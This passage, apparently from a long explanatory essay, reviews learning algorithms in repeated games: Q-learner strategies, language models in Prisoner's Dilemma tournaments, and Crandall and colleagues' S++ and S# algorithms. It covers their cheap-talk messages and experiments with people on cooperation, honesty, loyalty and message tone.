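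Where people and Q-learners both cooperated often, they used different mixes of strategies. People mostly used tit-for-tat and permanent punishment. The Q-learners also used tit-for-tat, but they rarely used permanent punishment when the same two programs trained together throughout. Many played win-stay-lose-shift, in which a player cooperates only if both players made the same choice in the previous round. If one of two players using this strategy defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation.

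Some of Kasberger and colleagues' learners cooperated only after both players had defected. Two learners that do this alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate in half the rounds. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes a similar alternation as a stage on the way to win-stay-lose-shift. While the learners alternate, the value they assign to defecting after mutual cooperation falls, until continuing to cooperate looks better. The proof requires several assumptions, and in simulations the learners failed to reach win-stay-lose-shift when any one of three assumptions did not hold. Some of Kasberger and colleagues' learners may have stopped at the intermediate stage.

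These strategies also depend on the training partners. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched the learners within larger groups, the alternating strategy disappeared and permanent punishment became common. A person playing with one of these programs might therefore face a forgiving or an unforgiving strategy, depending on a training decision unrelated to the game itself.

### Tournaments with language models

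Language models can enter these tournaments without training on the game, because they can read the rules and the history of play as text. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put models from OpenAI and Google into Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments with ten classic strategies. Each tournament began with 24 players, two copies of each strategy or model. After every phase, the strategies and models with higher scores gained copies, and the weakest could die out.

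The language models almost always survived. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative partners and retaliated against defectors, while OpenAI's models cooperated far more and did very badly in hostile conditions. Anthropic's Claude, which joined a final tournament, was the most forgiving. A simple program that estimated which of four strategies its partner was using and played the best reply also did well throughout.

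I would be cautious about treating these differences as the companies' characteristic styles, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each combination in their main experiment only once, with small models such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash that are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), which describes another tournament against classic strategies, also warns that the prompt heavily influences how a model plays. Rankings of language models therefore partly reflect the prompts used.

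*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) avoids some of this variation by having models write their strategies in advance. The researchers asked for aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies, converted the answers into code and entered the resulting programs in matches of 1,000 rounds. This tests how well a model can design a strategy, but not how well it can adjust to a partner during the game.

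A high cooperation rate doesn't show that a model cooperates for good reasons. According to Anwar and Georgalos, an earlier version of Kasberger and colleagues' paper had two copies of GPT-3.5 play each other. The copies cooperated at high rates but hardly responded to changes in the reward for cooperation or the chance of another round. Payne and Alloui-Cros found that their models did take the expected length of the game into account, so this unresponsiveness may have been a weakness of one early model. But all these language-model tournaments used the Prisoner's Dilemma, and generous tit-for-tat shows that doing well in that one game can reveal little about the other 143 games.

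## How the learner speaks and listens: S#

S++ performed best in the comparison of 25 algorithms but did not reliably cooperate with people. Crandall and colleagues suspected this was because it could neither send nor interpret cheap talk. They therefore built S#, which keeps the experts and aspiration level of S++ and adds signalling. S# sends messages generated by the expert it is currently following, and it uses its partner's proposals to narrow down the experts it considers next. In a game without messages, S# and S++ are the same algorithm.

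### Why most learners have nothing to say

Suppose a Q-learner has played the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat for a long time and gives the next round a weight of 0.8. It has learned only four numbers, each an estimate of the total payoff from taking one action in one situation.

| Partner's next move | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 15.0 | 14.6 |
| Defect | 12.0 | 10.6 |

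The learner cooperates because the numbers for cooperating are higher. A programmer could make it send the message "I'll cooperate", but the table contains nothing about what the partner should do, what will happen if the partner refuses, or whether the arrangement is fair. Early in the game the numbers also change from round to round, so a message that is accurate in one round could be wrong in the next. The knowledge of a learner built on a neural network is even harder to put into words, because it is spread over many weights, and a single weight rarely corresponds to one situation or action.

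A trigger strategy that offers mutual cooperation, by contrast, contains a joint plan, a condition for punishing the partner and a condition for stopping, each of which translates directly into a sentence that a person would understand. S++ follows one such expert at a time, so describing that expert also describes what S++ is doing. Crandall and colleagues relate this to explainable AI, a field that tries to make software's decisions understandable to people.

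### Three aims for the messages

Crandall and colleagues wanted messages that did not depend on the game, matched what S# went on to do, and could be understood by people. They based the messages on five ideas familiar to people that S++ already uses in every game.

| Idea | Where it occurs in S++ | What a message can express |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing results | S++ compares its payoffs with its aspiration level | Satisfaction, or a belief that both could earn more |
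| Fairness | The compromises range from even to lopsided | Whether a plan is fair or favours one player |
| Expectations | Each plan specifies both players' actions | A proposal, or a complaint when the partner departs from it |
| Punishment | A trigger strategy responds to profitable departures | A threat, or an announcement that punishment is coming |
| Forgiveness | The trigger strategy returns to its offer | An announcement that punishment is over |

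This works across games because very different games produce similar sets of compromises. Crandall and colleagues give the example of a micro-grid, in which two players with unequal payoffs share energy over many moves. S++ finds some plans there that are roughly fair and others that favour one side, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the same vocabulary fits both games.

Messages agree with actions because each expert proposes the plan it is about to follow. Neuroscience News quotes Crandall as saying that the algorithm is "programmed to not lie". However, S# can switch experts whenever results are disappointing, so a proposal to "always" cooperate accurately describes its current plan but does not guarantee future cooperation. Crandall and colleagues write only that S# typically carries out the plans it proposes. An honest proposal can also be unfair, since an expert whose plan gives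 S# 4 points and the partner 1.5 will propose that split.

### How each expert produces its messages

For each expert, S# computes a finite-state machine, which is a list of states with rules for which event leads from one state to another. S# uses a type called a Mealy machine, whose output depends on both the current state and the event, much as pressing the same button on a vending machine has a different result before and after payment. In S#, the events include "the partner kept to the plan", and the outputs are speech acts from a fixed list of 19.

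The machine for a trigger strategy starts by proposing the plan and threatening to punish the partner for not following it. It then moves through a series of states in which it expects the partner to comply, sending praise if the partner does and a complaint if not. If the partner profited from deviating, the machine also announces punishment and enters a punishment state. It stays there, expressing pleasure at the partner's reduced payoffs, until the punishment is complete. Then it forgives the partner and renews its proposal.

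The following example shows this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, assuming S# keeps the trigger strategy for mutual cooperation throughout. The partner defects in round 2 and continues to defect during the punishment. Players send messages before they act, so each message responds to the previous round.

| Round | Content of S#'s message | S#'s action | Partner's action | Payoffs (S#, partner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
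| 1 | Proposal to cooperate, with a threat | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Praise | Cooperate | Defect | 0, 5 |
| 3 | Complaint and announcement of punishment | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |
| 4 | Pleasure at the partner's lower payoff | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |
| 5 | Forgiveness and a renewed proposal | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3, 3 |

The partner gets 13 points instead of the 15 it would have earned from steady cooperation, while S# gets only 8. S++ would have chosen the same actions without sending messages, but its partner would have had to guess what the two defections meant. A partner who thought they meant cooperation was over might have defected in round 5 as well, which would have led to another punishment. The messages in rounds 3 and 5 make that mistake less likely.

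S# does not punish every departure from a plan. Suppose it proposes A and Z in the Alternator Game, which would give S# 100 points and its partner 40. If the partner plays X instead, both get nothing. The partner has gained nothing for S# to take back, so a complaint is enough.

Followers never punish, so their machines produce no messages announcing punishment or forgiveness. This keeps the messages accurate, but if S# proposes mutual cooperation without making a threat, an observant partner could conclude that S# is using a follower and will not punish a defection for the next few rounds.

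According to the fuller list given by Oudah and colleagues, S# sends a message when the game begins, when it selects a new strategy, when it accepts or rejects a proposal, and when it estimates that both players could be earning more. The message about a new strategy matters for honesty, because S# can use it to warn the partner that an earlier proposal no longer holds. Oudah and colleagues also wrote friendlier and ruder versions of the messages. They could do this without changing the events that trigger them, because S# stores the wording separately.

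### How proposals affect the choice of expert

S# listens only in a limited sense. It does not try to work out why the partner sent a message or what the partner believes. It checks the last joint plan that the partner proposed and looks for experts that fit the plan. For a follower or a trigger strategy, this means comparing the proposed sequence of actions with the sequence that the expert offers. S# then draws from

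eligible experts = {experts that fit the partner's last proposal and have potential ≥ α},

where α is the aspiration level, as before. If no expert meets both conditions, S# ignores the proposal and draws from all the experts whose potential is at least α, as S++ would.

In the earlier S++ example, the aspiration level fell from 4 to 3.19 and then to 2.59 as both players defected for two epochs of three rounds each. Suppose the partner proposes mutual cooperation the whole time.

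| Aspiration level | Experts that meet both conditions | What S# draws from |
|---|---|---|
| 3.19 | None, because the proposed plan pays only 3 | Every expert with a potential of at least 3.19 |
| 2.59 | The trigger strategy for (3, 3), and its follower if the partner's recent play fits the plan | Only these experts |

At 3.19, the proposal changes nothing. At 2.59, it removes the trigger strategy for (4, 1.5), which S++ could have drawn again, leading to three more rounds of mutual defection. Listening therefore shortens the search for an acceptable plan, but only once S# will accept the proposed plan.

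Only payoffs change the aspiration level, so a partner cannot lower it by talking. If the partner proposed (1.5, 4), S# would not consider the proposal until its aspiration level had fallen to 1.5, which would take 18 rounds of mutual defection in this example. At an aspiration level of 2.59, however, S# would take up a proposal that favours it, such as (4, 1.5), from a partner who was too generous or had misread the payoffs.

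Oudah and colleagues list separate messages for rejecting a proposal as unfair and for rejecting it out of distrust. This helps the partner, who can respond to the first by changing the proposal and to the second by keeping promises. But the word "unfair" may be misleading. If S# sends that message whenever a plan falls short of its aspiration level, then with an aspiration level of 3.19 it would reject equal payoffs of 3 each as unfair while demanding 4 for itself.

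The order of events also limits how quickly S# can respond to its partner's proposals. S# first selects an expert, which produces its messages, and each player sends its messages before seeing the partner's. A proposal therefore cannot influence S# until S# next selects an expert.

### A partner who promises and defects

A partner can abuse this rule by proposing mutual cooperation and then defecting. Crandall and colleagues point out that S# would keep accepting such proposals in the Prisoner's Dilemma whenever its aspiration level was 3 or lower.

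How much S# loses this way depends on the expert. If S# draws the follower, it gets 0 points and the partner gets 5 in every round until the end of the epoch. The follower's potential, under the definition Crandall used in 2014, then drops to zero because the partner's play does not fit the plan. The trigger strategy limits the loss but does not eliminate it, because S# cooperates once, punishes for two rounds, then forgives the partner and cooperates again.

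| Partner's behaviour towards the trigger strategy | S#'s average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes cooperation and cooperates | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Proposes cooperation and always defects | 0.67 | 2.33 |

S# would do better by always defecting, which secures 1 point per round. S++ could eventually switch to this, because low payoffs reduce its aspiration level until the maximin expert becomes eligible. But as long as S# accepts the partner's proposals, the trigger strategy for (3, 3) still meets both conditions, since its potential stays at 3. The set of eligible experts is therefore never empty, so S# never goes back to choosing from the wider set of experts, which would protect it.

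A patient partner has no reason to do this, since keeping the promise earns 3 points per round instead of 2.33, but an impatient partner does. If the partner values each round *w* times as much as the one before, a three-round cycle of broken promises is worth 5 + *w* + *w*², and three rounds of cooperation are worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*². Breaking promises is worth more when *w* + *w*² is below 1, which means *w* is below about 0.62.

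The first of S#'s two defences is to listen less often as the partner fails to follow through on more of its own proposals. When S# does not listen, it chooses among all the experts that meet its aspiration level, including the maximin expert and the model-based learner if they are eligible. By then, the model-based learner will have recorded that the partner defects after every outcome, and the best reply to that is to defect.

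The second defence is to stop sending messages when the partner repeatedly fails to follow S#'s proposals. Crandall and colleagues argue that honest messages expose S# to exploitation, and that people themselves use the silent treatment to punish others and show displeasure. Silence would, for example, prevent a partner from using the presence or absence of a threat to tell a trigger strategy from a follower. But a partner who has simply misunderstood the plan also stops getting explanations when they would be most useful.

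These defences respond to different behaviour. Suppose S# keeps demanding (4, 1.5), and the partner keeps refusing and proposes mutual cooperation instead. S# may fall silent because its proposals are not followed. But if the partner's offer is sincere, S# can keep listening and accept it once its aspiration level has fallen far enough. The difficult case is a partner who proposes cooperation, sees S# defect and then defects in return. If S# simply counted broken proposals, it would treat this partner as a liar, although the defection was a reasonable response to S#'s behaviour.

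### Describing plans in games with several moves

A player can describe a whole plan in the Prisoner's Dilemma by naming two actions, but a complete plan for the Block Game, where players take turns until each has picked three blocks, would have to cover every position that could arise. Because people do not talk about such games in this way, S# uses the same state machines as before but describes plans more generally, leaving the partner to work out the moves. It calls a plan "fair" or "cooperative" if both players would get similar payoffs. Otherwise, its message specifies only that "you" or "I" will get the higher payoff.

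S# also interprets its partner's proposals approximately. If the partner proposes something "fair", S# can look for experts whose payoffs are close to the Nash bargaining solution. This can lead to misunderstandings. A person who suggests being fair in the Block Game may mean the even split, while S# looks for the rotation, whose first round gives one player 40 points and the other 10. If S# takes the 40 points first, the person may think it has broken the agreement. S# can reduce this risk by announcing who will get the higher payoff in each round, but the person still has to realise that the announcements describe a fair rotation.

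Crandall and colleagues found that such general descriptions could be enough to communicate a plan to people. However, the people in the Block Game played with an early version called S#-, which sent messages but did not respond to people's messages. The result therefore supports sending vague proposals, as S# does, but does not show how well S# interprets vague proposals from people.

### Testing speaking and listening separately

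When Crandall and colleagues paired the algorithm with copies of itself, they found that speaking and listening each helped establish cooperation. They do not report the size of either effect, but they do compare the complete S# with S++ in 50 simulated games each of Chicken, the Alternator Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Copies of S++ already cooperated about as often as pairs of people who could exchange messages, and copies of S# cooperated much more consistently than those people. Messages also reduced the number of rounds pairs needed to reach two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation.

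Tests between copies of the learner cannot fully separate the value of speaking from the value of listening, because each is useful only if the other player can do its counterpart. A copy that does not listen has no other way to use a message, so speaking to it does not affect its actions, and listening to a silent copy is equally useless.

Copies also communicate with each other unusually easily, because they attach exactly the same meaning to each speech act, compute the same compromises from the description of the game, and propose only plans they intend to follow. A person may differ from the learner in all three ways.

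Two experiments by Oudah and colleagues provide better evidence on what each mechanism adds when the partner is a person. In the first, with 96 participants, some versions of the algorithms listened to proposals but never sent messages. These versions earned less and received less cooperation from their partners than the versions that also spoke. All the versions could listen, so the difference measures the value of speaking.

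The second experiment, with 48 participants, compared the complete S# with versions that could neither propose plans nor understand the partner's proposals. The complete S# did better on every measure, including payoffs and how willing people were to play with it again. One of the limited versions still sent friendly comments, but its results were not statistically distinguishable from those of a silent version. This suggests that the most useful messages are the ones that describe a plan, though the comments may still have had some value that an experiment this small could not detect. Because the limited versions lacked both abilities, the experiment does not show how much listening contributes by itself.

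### What the designers have to supply

The 2017 preprint describes S# as the first general-purpose algorithm that can quickly learn to cooperate with people in games its designers did not anticipate. It needs no examples of people playing the game and no new messages for each game. It computes the experts and their state machines automatically from a description of the game.

That description has to be complete, however, including the possible actions, how each stage leads to the next, and both players' payoffs. S# needs the partner's payoffs for its messages as well as its plans, because it announces punishment only after determining that the partner has profited. If those payoffs don't match what the partner wants, S# may accuse a partner who has gained nothing.

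The designers also supplied nearly everything that makes the messages sound human. They wrote the 19 speech acts, decided which event should produce which message, and created the general pattern of states for each type of expert. They also set the rules for distrust and silence and chose the words for fairness in games with several moves. S# learns which expert to follow, but it does not learn from experience whether a threat works better than a compliment, and it cannot invent new messages.

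In Crandall and colleagues' studies with messages, people also had to choose from a fixed list, so S# did not have to interpret ordinary language. A fixed list makes proposals easy to recognise but leaves out much of what people might want to say. A person who defected by accident, for example, could apologise or explain the mistake only if the list contained a suitable message. Oudah and colleagues let people write almost anything, but S#'s selection rule uses only proposals of a joint plan, so an apology would not have changed which experts it considered.

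## Experiments in which people played with S#

Crandall's group first had people play with S++ in silence, then gave the algorithm messages to send, and finally compared games with and without messages.

### Playing in silence

The 2014 experiment in *Learning in Repeated Games* involved 58 people at a university, nearly all of them graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. They played with each other, S++, a model-based reinforcement learner and a program similar to tit-for-tat. The paper omits the results for the last of these. Players could not send messages and did not know whether their partner was a person, but they could see both players' payoffs on the screen. Each game lasted 50 to 57 rounds, and nobody knew the length in advance.

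Two of the four games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, with the payoffs from the earlier examples rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The third, Shapley's game, is a variation on rock, paper, scissors in which at most one player scores a point each round. Players average a third of a point each per round if they choose at random, and half a point if they take turns winning. The researchers invented the fourth game, Chaos, so that the right action would not be obvious. Its payoffs also differ between the two players.

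Pairs of S++ earned more on average than pairs of people, and clearly more in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chaos. The S++ pairs' payoffs rose as the games went on, which was not consistently true of pairs of people. Chicken was harder for S++, because some pairs had still not moved from bullying to mutual yielding after 50 rounds.

The paper concludes that S++ was more successful overall than people, but its lead came from games with other machines. With human partners, S++ earned only about as much as people did. The lead is therefore an advantage mainly for an agent that will mostly meet software.

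Crandall and colleagues describe a four-game study that had the same main types of player and was probably the same experiment. They measured cooperation as well as payoffs, and their results look much less impressive. When S++ was paired with people, they played the Nash bargaining solution in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. According to the preprint, people cooperated with each other about as rarely.

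People were therefore a low standard to match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 and 1, for example, a pair that cooperates in 30 per cent of rounds and defects in the rest earns

0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 points each per round,

little more than half of what steady cooperation would bring.

Low pay may have contributed. Participants in the 2014 experiment received between $5 and $15, depending on their points. Each played at least 200 rounds, so the difference between the best and worst result in a round was worth at most about 5 cents. Some may not have thought it worth the effort to work out a better arrangement. S++ and people also had no way to explain themselves, so a person playing Chicken could not tell the opening moves of S++ from permanent bullying.

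### The first versions that talked

In *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner*, Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues (2015) write that random trial actions and slow learning had kept robots from learning while they interact with people. Algorithms such as S++ address slow learning, but the silent games suggest that learning faster is not enough.

*Learn to Collaborate with Humans* (Chenlinangjia, 2015), a master's thesis from the same group, studies Mega-S++, a relative of S++, with cheap talk added. It concludes that communication helped make up for the algorithms' weaknesses, even when the person and the robot had partly different goals.

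The thesis also compares the messages of high and low scorers. The high scorers opened with fair proposals and kept to them, while the low scorers failed to carry out their proposals. Keeping promises may have caused the higher scores, but rejection by partners could also explain the difference. Someone whose partner rejects a fair proposal will probably give up on it, and will score badly because of the rejection. The comparison alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the group returned to the question in its later work.

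### With and without messages

Crandall and colleagues' 2018 article reports three user studies in which 220 people played 472 repeated games. These totals appear to include the silent study, and some of the other participants played with an early version of the talking algorithm. The main evidence about the complete S# comes from the final study, which had 66 volunteers.

Participants played Chicken, the Alternator Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, with each other or with S#, through a computer interface that hid their partner's identity. In some conditions, both players could send messages at the start of each round, and people chose theirs from the same list of speech acts as S#.

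| Pairing | Mutual cooperation without messages | Mutual cooperation with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Infrequent | About twice as frequent |
| A person and S# | Infrequent | About twice as frequent |
| Two copies of S# | About as frequent as in the two pairings above with messages | Far more consistent than in any pairing with a person |

S# is identical to S++ in games without messages, so the learner and its experts were the same in both conditions. It is therefore reasonable to credit the improvement to communication. Messages also helped people and S# reach two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation sooner. But allowing messages changed two things at once, because people could both send messages to S# and receive them.

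Pairs of people gained about as much from the messages as pairs of a person and S# did. The list of messages therefore helped anyone who could use it sensibly, and S# could do so about as well as a person.

The comparison between two copies of S# and two people calls for more caution, because copies understand each other unusually easily. Their success shows the most that the messages can achieve, but not how well S# would do with a person who had more practice.

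### Threats, praise and guesses about the partner

Crandall and colleagues sorted the 19 speech acts into five groups, two of which they labelled "hate" and "threats". S# sent significantly more messages of both types than people did, while people sent significantly more praise. The difference follows from the design of S#, whose trigger strategies begin with a threat and include messages expressing pleasure when punishment reduces the partner's payoff.

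Players who had been able to exchange messages rated their partner on five-point scales for intelligence, clear intentions and useful communication. The ratings of S# and of human partners did not differ significantly. S#'s extra hostility evidently did not ruin people's opinion of it, but a gentler version might have earned better ratings. Oudah and colleagues tested this in their 2018 study by varying the tone.

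Participants also guessed whether their partner was human. Crandall and colleagues found no significant difference between how often participants judged S# to be human and how often they judged real people to be human. Everyone used the same ready-made sentences, which weakens this as evidence of humanlike behaviour, because participants could judge only from their partner's choice of sentences and moves in the game. S# did not have to write its own messages, answer questions or understand jokes.

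A failure to find a difference also doesn't show that the two rates were equal, because a moderate difference could easily have been missed. The article's analysis of how quickly players began to cooperate uses 36 pairings for each combination that included a person. With two groups of 36 guesses and rates near 50 per cent, a standard test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the true rates were roughly 30 percentage points apart.

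Participants were not told who their partner was, so the cooperation rates apply to people who were unsure whether they were playing with a machine. Cooperating with machines as often as with people also does not necessarily mean relating to them in the same way. In a later experiment that let people chat with a language model, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) found frequent cooperation but less trust than between people.

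### The Block Game

The three games in the final study have one move per round, whereas the Block Game tests whether messages still help when a round involves a series of choices. The players share nine blocks. They can either split them evenly for 18 points each or take turns collecting all the squares, so that each gets 40 points in one round and 10 in the next.

Taking turns is the Nash bargaining solution, which is easy to check if both players have the same maximin value *v*.

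| Arrangement | Product of gains |
|---|---|
| Even split in every round | (18 − *v*)² |
| Same player always collects the squares | (40 − *v*)(10 − *v*) |
| Players take turns collecting the squares | (25 − *v*)² |

The last product is 225 more than the one above it for any value of *v*. It is also larger than the product for the even split, because 25 is more than 18 and neither player would accept less than *v*.

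Taking turns requires trust, because the player who goes second gets 10 points in the first round, 8 fewer than from an even split. Over two rounds, this player gets 50 points if the partner keeps the bargain and 20 if the partner takes the squares again, compared with 36 from two even splits. For someone who looks only two rounds ahead, going second is worthwhile if the partner is at least 53 per cent likely to keep the bargain. A believable message about the next round could easily raise a player's confidence above that level.

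Players can also punish each other before a round is over. In an example from the preprint by Crandall and colleagues, one player takes a block that the other needs to complete the squares. The second player retaliates by stopping the first from completing a valid set either, and both lose points. A player who sees an unexpected move therefore has to decide immediately whether it was an attack, a mistake or part of a different plan.

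S++ did not usually establish good relationships with people in games of this kind. S#-, the early version that sent messages but ignored those it received, was more successful. Like people, it earned substantially more in the Block Game when it could send messages. Since S#- ignored its partners' messages, the improvement must have come from the effect of its own messages on them.

The preprint's main text attributes the Block Game result to S#, but the chart's caption names S#-. The published article corrects this and makes a more modest claim. It measures success by average payoff, so the result does not show directly how often the players adopted the rotation. The researchers installed S#- on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to play the game with people, but the article's results concern the algorithm, not the effect of a robot body.

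### Loyalty and honesty

Two people cooperated less consistently than two copies of S#, even though they could send each other the same messages. Crandall and colleagues attribute the difference to loyalty, which they define as not departing from mutual cooperation once it has lasted for two consecutive rounds, and honesty, which they define as keeping verbal commitments. S# was usually loyal and typically carried out its proposals, while many participants broke off successful cooperation and a sizeable share failed to keep some of their promises. Almost every player who broke off cooperation earned less as a result.

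The researchers then estimated how often pairs of people could have cooperated if everyone had been loyal and honest. The estimate came close to the rate for two copies of S#.

A made-up game of 50 rounds shows why such a correction can make a large difference. Two people promise to cooperate in rounds 3 and 4, but one of them defects both times. They first cooperate twice in a row in rounds 11 and 12. One defects in round 13, and they cooperate in only eight of the remaining rounds.

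| Assumption | Rounds of mutual cooperation | Share of the game |
|---|---|---|
| What the players did | 10 | 20% |
| Both are loyal | 40 | 80% |
| Both are loyal and honest | 48 | 96% |

Loyalty makes every round from 11 onwards cooperative. Honesty makes rounds 3 and 4 cooperative, and loyalty then extends this cooperation to the end of the game, so changing a few decisions changes nearly the whole game.

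The calculation's main weakness is its assumption that the players' other behaviour stays the same. People who had to keep their promises would probably make different ones. A participant who offered to cooperate while planning to defect might, if honest, have said nothing or demanded a larger share. The calculation keeps the offer and changes only the action, so it probably overestimates how much cooperation honesty would produce.

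Similarly, if people knew that their partner was loyal and would never break off cooperation, some would be tempted to exploit this. The calculation rules that out by making both players loyal at once. It also ignores why players broke off cooperation. Some may have been testing whether their partner would retaliate. Nearly all the players who broke off cooperation lost points, which suggests that partners usually did retaliate. With a more forgiving partner, the same test could have gained them points.

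Crandall and colleagues seem to have recognised the difficulty. In the preprint, they wrote that pairs of people "would have performed nearly as well" as pairs of S#. In the published article, they changed "would" to "could" and added the condition that all other behaviour remained unchanged. With that condition, the analysis is good evidence that broken promises and broken cooperation account for much of the gap in the recorded games. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if someone persuaded people to behave differently.

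The words "loyal" and "honest" may also suggest more goodwill than S# has. It would keep to a lopsided deal just as reliably if the deal met its aspiration level. The analysis counts loyalty only after the players have reached the Nash solution, where keeping to the deal benefits both.

### Where the results may not carry over

All three games in the final study are symmetric, which suggests an obvious fair result. The study therefore shows that S# can overcome distrust and agree on whose turn it is, but it does not test the harder disagreement in the concert game, where impartial people can favour different outcomes. Chaos was asymmetric, but people played it with S++ and without messages. Both sides knew all the payoffs in these games, so neither had to find out what the other wanted.

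The claim that S# cooperated as well as people do is harder to interpret because the people it matched could only send messages from a fixed list. Free text had a stronger effect in Agranov's survey, so two people who could talk freely might have cooperated more often than the human pairs in the final study.

Participants were also few and not very varied. Most of those in the silent experiment were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. People with less experience of formal puzzles might find a table of payoffs harder to read, and rely more on the messages or misunderstand them more often. *Learning in Repeated Games* also warns that people's behaviour in repeated games is sensitive to how researchers present the game, how much time players have and whether random errors occur. The researchers had not yet varied any of these conditions.

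None of the studies is an independent replication, because Crandall co-authored each paper and supervised the thesis. According to the 2018 article, anyone can contact him for the data and the implementation of S#. Another team could therefore repeat the experiment with the original program and new participants to test whether the doubling depends on one group's people or procedures.

People played with S# and its early version in only five games. Crandall and colleagues chose these games to represent different classes, and they argue that S#'s success with other algorithms across all the two-action games gives some confidence that the results will generalise. This argument is weakened by their study without messages, in which S++ failed to cooperate reliably with people even though it had also done very well with other algorithms across those games. The variety of the five games is better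 evidence that the results will generalise, since messages helped both in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the main problem is the temptation to defect, and in the Alternator Game, where the players also have to coordinate.

Every game also had two players, which makes punishment simple. In a group of three, a player who defects to punish one partner may also hurt the other, who has done nothing wrong and may retaliate. The punisher would have to make clear whom a threat was meant for, and then punish that player without ending cooperation with the third.

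## Tone, influence and telling people they face a machine

S# sent its partners more threats and hostile messages than people did, and nobody told those partners they were playing with a program. A designer can change the wording of the messages and whether people are told they face a machine without altering how the learner chooses its actions. Both changes affect how much people cooperate and what they think of the machine.

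### Measuring more than points

The tournaments ranked algorithms by their own payoffs. Oudah and colleagues argue that payoffs alone are not enough to judge a machine that deals with people, because people who dislike it may refuse to deal with it again. They use two measures of how well a machine "influences people" and two of how well it "wins friends".

| Measure | Class | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
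| Partner cooperation | Influence | Share of rounds in which the person's action was the best one for the machine, given what the machine did |
| Payoff | Influence | The machine's average points per round |
| Attraction | Friends | One point if the person would play with the machine again, and another if it was their favourite of four partners |
| Character | Friends | Average of eight ratings, such as likable, trustworthy, selfish and vengeful, with the negative ones reversed |

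The first measure counts submission as cooperation. In Chicken, a person who yields in every round scores 100 per cent on this measure, even if the machine insists every time and leaves them with 33 points. A machine that successfully bullies people would therefore do very well on both measures of influence. The character ratings may reveal the bullying, but only if the person recognises it.

Ratings also depend on the game. The study used the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Alternator Game and a fourth game, Endless, which favours the machine. The table lists the person's points first.

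| | Machine chooses X | Machine chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Person chooses A** | 33, 67 | 67, 100 |
| **Person chooses B** | 0, 33 | 100, 0 |

In Endless, cooperation means that the person plays A and the machine plays Y. The person can then gain by switching to B, the machine's best reply to B is X, the person's best reply to X is A, and the machine then does best to return to Y. Because the best replies form a cycle, no pair of actions is stable in a single round. Participants rated their partners as more selfish in Endless than in any of the other games. Oudah and colleagues attribute this mainly to the payoffs, which the machine did not choose and which give it more than the person even when both cooperate.

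### Four ways to deliver the same plan

In the first study, 96 volunteers at the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi played each game for 50 rounds. Half played with S# and half with EEE#, which sends similar messages and, like EEE, usually follows the expert with the best record. Each participant received a different style of message in each game. The courteous style followed the advice in Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, and the insulting style did the opposite.

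| Style | After the partner gains by defecting | After punishing the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Courteous | Mentions a small penalty, then a return to cooperation | Apologises |
| Insulting | Promises that the partner will suffer | Gloats |
| Factual | Announces punishment | Reports that it has punished the partner |
| Silent | – | – |

The three speaking styles used identical words to propose a plan. The silent version only listened.

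S# and EEE# differed mostly in how much they tolerated. When a partner exploited it, S# retaliated immediately 76 per cent of the time and EEE# only 27 per cent. EEE# is also slower to stop believing promises. If an expert fits the partner's last proposal, EEE# estimates its value as

*q* × (payoff promised by the proposal) + (1 − *q*) × (payoff the expert has earned so far),

where *q* = 1/(1 + *r*/9) and *r* is the number of rounds for which EEE# has followed that expert. Suppose that a person in the study's Prisoner's Dilemma keeps promising mutual cooperation, worth 60 points each, and keeps defecting. An expert that always cooperates earns nothing from this person. Yet its estimated value stays above 20 points, the payoff from mutual defection, until EEE# has followed it for 18 rounds.

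The next table lists the differences between styles that were statistically significant across both learners. The *p* value is the probability that chance would produce a difference at least that large if the styles were equally good.

| Measure | Style that did worse | Styles that did better |
|---|---|---|
| Partner cooperation | Silent | Courteous, factual and insulting (*p* < 0.001 for each) |
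| Payoff | Silent | Courteous, factual and insulting (*p* < 0.001 for each) |
| Character | Insulting | Courteous (*p* = 0.001), factual (*p* = 0.006) |
| Attraction | Silent | Courteous (*p* = 0.015), factual (*p* = 0.031) |

Even rude messages brought more cooperation than silence, probably because they contained the same proposals as the polite ones. This casts doubt on one of S#'s defences, which is to speak less often when its partner ignores its proposals. According to the formula in the study's supplement, the chance that the machine speaks falls by ten percentage points with each ignored proposal and reaches 10 per cent after nine. A polite machine with an uncooperative partner therefore becomes almost silent, and the silent version got the least cooperation.

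The courteous and factual styles did not differ significantly on any measure. The factual version never praised anyone or apologised, and it threatened punishment openly, so people evidently mind a plain threat less than an insult. Avoiding abuse seems to matter more than adding praise or apologies.

When the machines could send messages, S# earned more than EEE# whether the messages were courteous (*p* < 0.001), insulting (*p* = 0.001) or factual (*p* = 0.015). Pairs also reached the fair outcome more often with S#, so bullying does not explain all of its advantage. But participants earned more with EEE#, and they rated S# as more selfish and more vengeful. These differences are less clear in the combined character score, where the gap between the two learners across all eight ratings fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.052).

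Among the silent versions, EEE# did better than S# in partner cooperation (*p* = 0.031) and in character (*p* = 0.003). A strict machine depends more on explanation than a lenient one does, because if it punishes people without telling them why, they have little reason to expect it to cooperate.

### Do speed, courtesy and explanation suffice?

Oudah and colleagues conclude that three properties together are enough to win friends and influence people: learning an effective strategy quickly, following Carnegie's principles, and explaining plans in terms that people understand. Their second study, with 48 participants at Brigham Young University, tested the third property by comparing the courteous S# with limited courteous, insulting and silent versions that could neither state nor understand plans.

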